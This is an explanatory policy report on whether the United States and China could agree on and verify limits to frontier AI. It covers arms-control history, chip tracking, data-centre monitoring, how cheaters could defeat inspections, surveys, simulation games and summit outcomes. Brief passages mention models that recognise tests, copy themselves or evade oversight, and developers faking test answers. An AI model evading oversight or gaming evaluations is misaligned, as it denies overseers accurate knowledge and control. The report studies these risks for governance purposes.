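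Even nuclear enemies could cooperate on safety, but only to a limited extent. Another study that Hatz reviews finds that rivals could share simple safety methods fairly easily, but complex ones required close contact between engineers, which risked exposing secrets and so required trust. Xiao's hope that AI cooperation can do without trust is therefore more realistic for warnings and general principles than for detailed work on controlling a frontier model.

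### When rivals have kept agreements

The record does not support the claim that institutions simply fail. Rival powers have destroyed missiles, shared warnings about accidents and phased out useful chemicals. They did so under conditions that are often missing:

1. Each side wanted the limit more than the freedom it gave up. Usually the weapon had become too expensive or less useful, or the limit fell mainly on other countries.
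2. Neither side thought that the terms would keep it permanently behind. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922, but resentment of that ratio helped to end the treaty.
3. Each side could notice a serious breach in time, without relying on the other's word. Satellites could count missile silos, but nobody could count germs.
4. Somebody was willing to respond to a breach, and the offender could not easily block the response.
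5. Members could change the terms as the technology changed. They did this in the Montreal Protocol, while the 1972 missile agreement left warheads free to multiply.
6. The agreement had enough support at home to survive a new government, which the Iran deal did not.

An agreement can last for a time without meeting all six conditions, as the Washington Naval Treaty did. The list also comes from the same few cases it explains, so nobody has tested it independently. It is still useful for sorting AI proposals. A warning system for accidents meets most of the conditions, although outsiders might not notice if a government stayed silent about one. A shared limit on frontier AI would have difficulty meeting at least the first three, since both countries want more capable models, one has far more compute than the other, and much of the work is invisible from outside.

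Pessimists can also point out that most of these successes did not limit the sources of great-power strength. The United States and the Soviet Union kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other even after their deepest cuts. The main exception is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which five competing navies accepted limits on battleships for more than a decade, even though battleships were then the chief measure of naval power.

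## Technical studies of whether an agreement could be checked and kept

A rival can see a large data centre from outside, but not what its chips are doing. It needs access to find that out, and this access may reveal secrets.

### Inspection against secrecy

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states keep paying for arms races when an agreement would save both sides money. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, since a state could let its rival inspect its forces, but inspections may reveal too much. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns where its defences are weak.

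In their model, one state might secretly arm and another watches it. A round of secret work costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success is worth *G* to the cheater. The agreement saves the two states *S* in total, which the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. Monitoring catches an unsuccessful attempt with probability *τ*. Leaving out the discount for time, the agreement deters cheating when

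[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, either because its new weapon becomes known or because monitoring catches the attempt first. The right side is the cheater's expected gain. With invented values of 0.1 for *λ*, 1 for *k* and 10 for *S*, monitoring has to catch at least 22% of attempts if *G* is 40 and at least 67% if *G* is 80.

The detection rate also has an upper limit, because inspections can reveal so much that the watching state is tempted to attack. Suppose this happens once inspections catch more than half of all attempts to cheat. The first agreement can then work with any detection rate between 22% and 50%, but the second, which would also benefit both states, cannot work at all. Coe and Vaynman show that some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed nothing useful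 for war.

Iraq, one of their cases, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies took the lack of evidence as a sign of skilful hiding, and the United States invaded in 2003.

AI looks like a hard case because verifying an agreement would mean checking the chips that train frontier models, and those chips also hold the models' secret weights and training code.

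### Telling civilian from military use

Many technologies have both civilian and military uses, but some are much easier to control than others. An article in War on the Rocks explains why with a comparison by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are easy to recognise, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

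Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. Close inspection also reveals more information unrelated to the agreement if the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear power has only the first problem. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make bomb material, but inspectors there learn little about the country's army. Satellites had both problems by the late 1970s, when Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons, and those talks failed.

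The same AI model can repair a company's software or find ways to attack it, and companies and armies are using such models in much of their work. An agreement that banned only military uses would therefore be extremely hard to check.

To check a limit on the size of training runs, inspectors only have to measure how much computing somebody used, without determining what it was for. But the limit also restricts civilian models, and it doesn't solve the secrecy problem, because inspectors still have to measure the computing inside the data centres.

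### Five ways to check a limit on training

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into three parts. Because a cheater will exploit the weakest part, inspectors have to confirm all three: that declared work is what its owner says it is, that known data centres are not used for undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

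| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Readiness | How a cheater could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Chips that go missing | Who has how many chips, and where | Partly ready | Smuggling, or using chips sold before tracking began |
| Observing data centres from outside | Large undeclared sites | Little | Ready for large sites | Small or disguised sites |
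| Records of what chips did | Forbidden training at a known site | Possibly weights, code and data | Prototypes | False records or tampered devices |
| Inspection on site | Undeclared chips, broken seals | Whatever inspectors can see | Ready, if governments agree | Keeping inspectors away from some sites |
| Reports by insiders | Any breach that staff know about | Whatever the insider tells | Ready, but of uncertain value | A small and loyal team |

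### Counting and locating chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider new chips fairly easy to track because the supply chain depends on so few companies. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Smuggled chips are especially likely to be among them, because smugglers avoid leaving records.

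*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests simpler checks for enforcing American export controls. An official could inspect a data centre by video, or ask its owner at short notice to send back chips chosen at random. An owner who had secretly passed the chips on could not return them. The paper rates return requests as relatively invasive, and video inspections as invasive only while the owner sets them up. Using both checks on exports first would show whether they work well enough for a treaty.

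### Observing data centres from outside

Satellites can look for data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of its size. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that. Smaller sites are harder to identify because the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container.

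Electricity records have similar limits, since a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. If a state hides its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Their 10,000-chip threshold is based on a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may detect smaller sites.

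How much this matters depends on where the limit is. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training might use 40% of that. At this rate, a hidden site would reach three limits that different groups have proposed in the following times:

| Limit on training (operations) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 9½ months | 29 days | 3 days |
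| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 9½ months |

The lowest limit comes from a draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation, published in 2025 to prevent the early creation of superintelligence. A site too small for satellites to recognise could exceed this limit within a month, so the draft also requires monitoring of groups of chips as small as the equivalent of 16 H100s. Nobody could find those from outside, so monitoring them would have to rely on tracking and informants. The highest limit is much easier to check but allows much more capable models.

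### Records of what the chips did

Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to find out what a known data centre is doing. Security features inside the chips could log their work. Network taps, devices attached to the cables between chips, could copy the data passing through. Sensors could measure power use while a separate group of trusted computers repeats part of the declared work.

For the last method, the developer keeps a sealed record of its code and data, along with regular snapshots of the model during training. The verifier picks stretches of training at random, reruns each from one snapshot to the next, and compares the results. Sixty checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false stretch if 5% are false, but only a 45% chance if 1% are. The power readings help show whether the declared work accounts for everything the site could have computed. Small breaches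 can fall within the margin of error, so the method suits large training runs best.

The rerun need not expose the model if it runs on a machine that both sides trust and that reports only whether the check succeeded. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose a whole data centre of this kind, verified by both governments, and simple monitoring hardware in other data centres. They think this could work within a few years if states made a serious effort.

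*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks 20 mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties, including meters on chips and proofs of what a training run did, are still in research and development. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until there is much more progress. They also point to the problem of untrusted suppliers. Beijing and Washington have little reason to trust security features in chips from each other's countries.

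Engineers began building verification prototypes in 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two. Amodo is combining network taps with reruns on one rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed that a government-funded team tries to defeat, with a commitment to publish both failures and successes. Amodo reports no results for either prototype, and success on one rack would not show that the method works in a data centre with 100,000 chips or against a government determined to cheat.

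One crude alternative is for a state to switch off its chips and let inspectors confirm that they have no power. This exposes very little information, but the owner loses everything the chips could have earned.

### Inspectors and insiders

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. Inspectors can count chips, check seals and cameras, and arrive at short notice. A refusal to admit them is a warning sign, but a government may refuse for reasons other than hiding a violation, as Iraq did, particularly if the chips are in a military data centre. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI chips away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspections expose less sensitive information.

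Insiders can report violations that monitoring devices would miss. Suppose 200 people know about a secret training run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will report it. With 20 people, the chance is 18%. In practice, their decisions would not be independent, because a government can choose loyal staff and punish anyone who talks. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively easy to set up, but cannot say how well they would work. These methods would probably become less useful as AI does more of the research, because fewer people would need to know about a training run.

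### Why checking could get harder

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Barnett, who works at MIRI, lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and judges how easily governments could reverse each.

Better algorithms are among the hardest developments to reverse. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. At the slow rate, 10,000 would be enough after about two years and 1,000 after about four. At the fast rate, each tenfold drop would take about seven months. A limit high enough for satellites to help check would then no longer cover dangerous models, and governments would have to lower it to a level that satellites cannot check. Spreading training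 across many small sites would cause a similar problem.

Barnett would therefore restrict some AI research as well, and those restrictions would also need to be verified. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests, for example, that inspectors could review training data to see whether a developer had used forbidden AI-generated text, but it also notes that it may be hard to define in an agreement which improvements are forbidden.

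It is much easier to prevent a dangerous model from being trained than to get rid of it afterward. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

Barnett classifies states' refusal to accept inspection as reversible, but the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If that is right, a government that waits until an agreement is politically acceptable may find that it can no longer be enforced. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and recommends acting early. Some of the recommended steps, such as sharing the locations of major data centres, would require little sacrifice, but others could make agreement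 harder. Barnett wants to keep chip production concentrated, for example by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment, and Beijing is unlikely to welcome a plan that keeps it dependent on American allies.

### How an agreement might end

States may be more willing to accept a limit if they know when it will end. Finke found that none of the treaties he examined, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate change, defines a condition for ending the whole treaty once its purpose has been achieved.

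For AI, such a condition would require measuring whether development had become safe, which is difficult. In one study that Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours on a system, and none of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A simpler condition, such as a period without serious accidents, would be easier to confirm, but it would provide little evidence about more powerful models, and a state that wanted to prolong the limit could deliberately cause an accident.

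Finke therefore recommends a limit lasting five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. The end date makes signing less risky, since no state commits forever. But it gives companies time to prepare for a burst of training on the day the limit expires. Any member that expected to win that race would have a reason to block an extension.

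### Reassurance without a treaty

A state can also try to reassure its rival without asking for anything in return. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that a country that feared this might attack first.

A government can easily make a promise it does not intend to keep, and even a large sacrifice may not prove its intentions. Suppose that avoiding such an attack is worth 10 to a peaceful United States, but 60 to an aggressive one that plans to dominate its rivals later. An aggressive government would be willing to make any sacrifice that a peaceful one would make, so rivals could not use the sacrifice to tell them apart. A deposit that the United States lost only if it broke its promise would work better, but it would have to be worth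 more than the 50 that the United States would gain from aggression. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many American chips, as the deposit, in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Patell and Guest accept that this is far outside what any American government would consider today.

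More modest steps include giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons developed with AI, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. A later president could undo many of these steps. Still, a rival that is unsure whether such powerful AI is possible, or whether the United States would misuse it, may need little reassurance to decide against war.

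Reassurance of this kind does not limit AI development, so it can't replace an agreement that does. Its strongest form also has the same verification problem. A promise that American models cannot help attack China is worth little unless China can confirm that there are no secret models without that restriction.

### Would governments accept inspection?

Engineers can make inspection less intrusive, but governments still have to want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before it makes sense to ask how to enforce it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop an agreement before any technical limit does. They leave out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is the hardest part for rivals.

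The objection is right about the present, but governments' openness to a deal depends partly on how risky they think inspections would be. Coe and Vaynman compare two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s. In the first, governments thought inspections would reveal too much. By the second, they thought that risk was mild, and an agreement with inspections became possible. Harack and colleagues also say that new ways of verifying missiles gave negotiators more options.

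Politics can change quickly. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to arms control. Verification equipment takes years to develop, so it would have to exist before such an opening came.

Better verification technology would leave two obstacles. A government that expects to win the AI race may not want any limit, even if the checks revealed none of its secrets. Someone also has to act when a check finds cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper critical of arms control, argues that Washington is often reluctant to respond to cheating because it wants to protect the negotiations.

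### Tasks that need little checking

Some agreements create little temptation to cheat. In the example above, monitoring is unnecessary if successful cheating is worth 20 or less, because the cheater would risk more than it could expect to gain.

Warnings about AI accidents are probably in this group, since a government loses little if its rival stays silent. A government may still withhold details that reveal a weakness or a secret project, so warnings would work best for faults that both countries' systems might share.

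Harack and colleagues judge several other kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them in 2025, and whether they could do so after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Perhaps |
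| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

A rival government could only partly check a rule that developers must test their models for dangerous abilities. Once a model is public, the rival can run its own tests without entering a data centre. But Baker and colleagues point out that such tests miss models a developer keeps to itself, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the tests and fake the answers. For secret models, a testing rule would need almost as much inspection as a limit on training.

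## Policy documents, opinion surveys and simulation games

Better inspections would achieve little if the US and Chinese governments worried about different dangers. Researchers have tried to find out how far the two countries agree by comparing their policy documents, polling their citizens and observing simulation games in which people play the two governments.

### What the two countries have written about AI

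*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. They include regulations, technical standards, company reports and draft laws by Chinese scholars. Researchers read each document line by line in its original language and labelled 430 passages by the risk or policy they concerned. Two authors then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic, and settled differences between their judgments by discussion.

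They called the overlap strong if most or all of the passages agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different views or priorities.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing models, including by simulated attack; outside audits; registration or licensing; labelling AI-generated content |
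| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and compute; liability; trial schemes |

The countries agree most where they have the least to give up, such as on software reliability, which no government opposes. Their positions overlap weakly on some other topics, including the limits on compute that many treaty proposals depend on.

Some of the moderate overlap comes from the United States and China using the same word for different things. Both have required some form of registration, for example. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made American developers report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. China requires companies to register services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, whatever their size.

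Testing for dangerous capabilities has the same problem. A Chinese state-linked institute tested how models handled questions about hazardous chemicals, but it classed these questions as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. Biden's order focused on how much more help AI would give a weapon-maker than the internet already does. If the two governments agreed to test for "dangerous" models, Chinese testers might look mainly for forbidden content and American testers for help with weapons.

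Governments can also share a fear because each sees the other as the threat. The United States and China both worry about AI-assisted hacking, but Washington restricted some American investment abroad partly to keep "countries of concern", by which it meant China, from improving their cyber capabilities. The argument from shared incentives depends on dangers that threaten both countries from outside the rivalry, such as terrorists or a system that escapes control. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in China about models that copy themselves or evade oversight, but far more discussion of loss of control in the United States.

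This comparison has weaknesses too. Siddiqui and colleagues did not measure how consistently different researchers would have labelled the same passage. The study also partly compares Chinese companies with the American government, because companies wrote 48% of the Chinese passages and only 12% of the American ones, while 85% of the American passages came from the executive branch.

Much of the American material came from Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the study appeared. Siddiqui and colleagues expect some continuity between presidents in setting technical standards, restricting chip exports and occasionally negotiating with China. That is reasonable, but continued chip restrictions would reflect continued rivalry with China.

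### Who should make the rules?

Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. Camp and Bachman (2025) included diplomacy in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons. They found that the two governments disagree about how much authority the United Nations should have over AI and which values the rules should reflect, and they called the results of official talks modest.

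These findings are compatible with the overlap in domestic documents, because two governments can both want reliable AI and still refuse to let the same body define "reliable". Camp and Bachman suggest talks on military AI, a summit between the presidents, and more engineers in unofficial dialogues. If cooperation with China proves impossible, they want Washington to work with Britain and Japan instead.

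Similar policies can even be a bad sign, because two countries that both want to dominate have the same goal and at most one of them can achieve it. *Global cooperation on AI governance under way* (Singh, 2026) describes an analysis of national AI strategies, which more than 70 countries have published since 2016. Singh's team used topic modelling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. European Union countries resembled one another, as did Latin American ones, but neither the United States nor China clustered with any other state. According to Singh, each has its own strategy, concerned mainly with global dominance, research and scientific expertise.

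Singh is more hopeful about other countries. Developing countries are copying India's digital system for identity and payments, which Singh sees as something like cooperation. But a government can copy a system without promising anything, so copying is poor evidence that governments would accept limits.

### Agreement among scientists

American and Chinese researchers agree more closely than their governments do. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of a meeting Singapore hosted in May 2026, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the American side, and of Alibaba, Huawei and Tsinghua University on the Chinese side.

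The contributors agreed on research in four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems once they are in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse. The last became a separate area in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Their priorities include tests that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested, and ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models so that nobody can easily train it back in.

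Loss of control is one of the Chinese scientists' main concerns, although Siddiqui and colleagues found it much less often in Chinese documents than in American ones. Chinese scientists may be more worried than Chinese officials, or opinion in China may have changed in the two years between the studies.

People who attend a meeting on AI safety are likely to care about it already, so their agreement is weak evidence of what their colleagues at home think. The participants also agreed only on what to study. The contributors call their work a scientific consensus, not a policy document, and they expect research to be harder to share when it involves sensitive intellectual property. Government bodies from Britain, Japan, South Korea and India took part, along with a Chinese state-linked institute, but no American agency did.

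The contributors also think that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. If they are right, a lack of scientific agreement is not the main obstacle.

### What Americans want

Most Americans want AI regulated, but their answers depend on whether a question mentions falling behind other countries. In 2025 Gallup found that 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. The question did not mention that another country might take the lead.

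Polls that raised the possibility of falling behind China had mixed results. In April 2026, a majority of voters still chose stricter rules, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. In a Politico poll that September, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Many people evidently fear both AI and losing to China.

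The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and preferred them to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. But 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats also supported export controls on AI software and hardware, which make Beijing less willing to cooperate.

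*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes the most direct evidence about international oversight, a RAND survey of 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. The survey asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and none of the above.

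On the question of who should run AI systems, "none of the above" was the most popular single answer. More than half of those who chose another option picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership. Sargent and colleagues take this as a sign that Americans are open to international oversight. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a public-private partnership can be entirely American, and a multinational one could consist of the United States and its allies. Views on who should run AI systems may also differ from views on oversight, since someone might trust an international body to inspect American models but not to operate them.

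The survey also asked people to rate several statements from one to ten. About 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership at six or more. Sargent and colleagues then estimated how these ratings affected the choice of overseer, holding age, income and sex constant. Each extra point for the importance of monitoring AI raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%. Each extra point of concern about China raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14%, but had no clear effect on support for a multinational partnership.

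People can want an agreement on AI without expecting one. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause in advanced AI until developers proved it safe. International scientific organisations were among respondents' top choices to decide how it should develop. But a majority still expected somebody to build superhuman AI. The institute's campaigning is a reason for some caution about its choice of questions, but that last result does not help its cause.

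### Missing evidence from China

Nobody appears to have published a comparable national poll on whether Chinese people would support an AI agreement with the United States. The closest substitute is *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*, a 2024 survey of students at elite Chinese universities. About 61% thought AI would not be developed safely unless the two countries cooperated, and about 26% thought it would be safe regardless of how much the countries cooperated. Some of these students may later advise the government, but they are not typical of the public.

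The students were less worried about extinction than about surveillance or misinformation. The Jamestown Foundation, which also published the results, reports that they ranked AI that pursues the wrong goals last among possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. In the United States, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of people were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. The two results are not directly comparable, because they are two years apart and a person can worry about AI and still think nuclear war more likely to kill everyone.

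Polls on relations in general suggest that many Chinese people distrust the United States but would still cooperate with it:

- Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, found in spring 2025 that only 17% saw the United States as a friend. A majority wanted Beijing to combine cooperation with containment.
- In Center for International Security and Strategy's *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security*, a Tsinghua University survey, respondents thought Washington was trying to hold China back but still supported trade with it.
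- The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity*, based mainly on 2,506 people surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026, describes the United States as a threat with which the Chinese public thinks China could cooperate.

American attitudes have also softened. Kafura (2026) reports in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* that more than half of Americans, including a growing number of Republicans, now support cooperation and engagement with China.

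This is the kind of cooperation without trust that Xiao thinks possible. But supporting trade with a rival is easier than letting its inspectors into a data centre. And because the Chinese government does not have to win elections, even a large public majority for an AI treaty would be weak evidence of what it would sign.

### Playing out the race

Unlike opinion polls, which record people's preferences, simulation games put players under some of the pressures that a government faces. In Intelligence Rising, the best documented game about an AI race, players take the roles of governments and companies competing to build increasingly capable AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a typical session with four teams, such as the United States, China, OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours. The game's creators also made an online version but find the results of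 the board game more instructive.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. In the games, racing tended to make the simulated world less stable, and international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players repeatedly made international agreements, which often came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

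The simulation games provide some support for both arguments about AI governance. Players in the role of rivals found reasons to cooperate, as the argument from shared incentives predicts, but reaching an agreement did not ensure that it would last.

The evidence is weak, however, because the facilitators were describing patterns they had noticed, not testing a hypothesis. They may remember dramatic games better than dull ones, and they helped run the games they were judging. Also, if the rules make careless development likely to end in disaster, players will learn that cooperation is necessary, whether or not this is true of real AI.

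A controlled trial would change one condition and keep the rest the same. Suppose organisers ran 40 games and let the teams inspect each other's data centres in 20 of them, chosen at random. If agreements survived in 12 of those 20 games and in only 6 of the others, inspections would seem to help. But a gap at least that large would appear about one time in nine if inspections made no difference, so 40 games might be too few.

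More experienced players would address a different weakness of these games. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members in an AI crisis. Such officials know what a minister can do. According to its *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND has also run hundreds of AI crisis games for policymakers and others. Still, officials who give up a lead in AI during a game do not have to justify it to a president, a party or an army.

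### From shared concern to action

Public concern about AI does not reliably turn into policy. Sargent and colleagues surveyed Americans about two months after Trump revoked Biden's order, and 78% rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI at six or more out of ten. The president could revoke the order even though the public still cared about safety. A popular position may have little influence if few people base their votes on it.

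Comparing documents also tends to lead negotiators towards shallow agreements. If both countries already require companies to test their models, a treaty that requires testing will be easy to sign but will change little. It could still be useful if it led both countries to use the same tests.

Rivals can also reach an agreement when their aims are quite different, as Iran and the other parties did in the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States and China might likewise trade concessions on different subjects, such as access to chips in return for limits on releasing model weights. Someone comparing their policy documents would classify both subjects as disagreements and could miss the possible deal.

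## The record of worldwide AI forums since 2023

Governments have had several chances since 2023 to act on their shared concerns. They have held four summits on AI, linked their testing institutes in a network, set up two United Nations bodies and continued older talks on autonomous weapons. China and 36 other states have signed up to a new organisation. The important facts about each forum are who joined, what they promised, whether the promise was binding, and what happened next.

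### Four summits

| Summit | Signatories of the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Attended but did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries | Signed | Signed |

None of these texts is binding. At Bletchley Park in Britain, the signatories agreed that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm, and they agreed to study the danger together. This committed them to very little, though it was unusual for the United States and China to sign the same warning. The most lasting result is an expert report on AI risks led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 30 countries, including the United States and China, named advisers for the first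 full edition in January 2025. The United States declined to back the second edition a year later.

In Seoul, ministers promised that by the next summit they would work out thresholds above which a model's risks would count as severe. The statement from that summit, held in Paris, contained no such thresholds.

The Paris hosts widened the agenda to include subjects such as sustainability and access to AI in poorer countries. Nawar, an economist at Cairo University, reports in *Global AI governance at a crossroads* that the United States and Britain found the resulting statement too vague in practice and too weak on national security. Nawar thinks the American government also feared that the statement would lead to international limits on American technology, but found the New Delhi declaration acceptable because it stayed voluntary. The Paris statement was voluntary too, however, so the American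 government may have objected less to the text than to the European hosts' move towards comprehensive standards.

The New Delhi declaration deals largely with digital infrastructure and social inclusion. The summit also brought announcements of more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment, so the series of meetings, which began out of fear of catastrophe, had become partly commercial.

The number of governments signing summit declarations rose each time after Seoul, which is poor evidence of growing agreement. Britain invited only a few dozen governments to Bletchley Park, while India invited far more to its summit and asked them to sign a less demanding declaration.

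### What companies did with their Seoul promises

Sixteen companies made separate voluntary commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories included the leading American developers and Zhipu AI from China. Each promised to publish a safety policy before the Paris summit, explaining how it would measure severe risks and what level of risk it would not tolerate. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

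By spring 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety policy, but none of the Chinese signatories had. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the promise persuaded at most nine companies to publish one.

Publishing a policy also doesn't ensure that a company will follow it. Each company chose its own limits, and nobody outside had the authority to decide whether it had crossed them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitment to openness because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google said it had kept its promises. California has since made part of the practice compulsory by requiring large developers there to publish safety policies from January 2026.

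### The network of testing institutes

The Seoul summit also led to a network of government institutes that test AI models. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. China has a counterpart to these institutes but is not a member. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 AI agreements and institutions and gave this network the lowest score for breadth of membership. It is hardly a worldwide forum, but a wider agreement could one day use its tests.

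Members promised to share methods and run tests together, but they were not required to accept one another's results. They have since carried out several joint exercises, including tests of models in languages other than English.

The institutes' names and purposes have changed. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with instructions to assess rival countries' models and to guard American companies against foreign rules that the US government considers burdensome. The institutes' international network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

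The technical work continued, and the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, after all three name changes. But the two countries are allies, and their joint test did nothing to bring Chinese testers into a common system.

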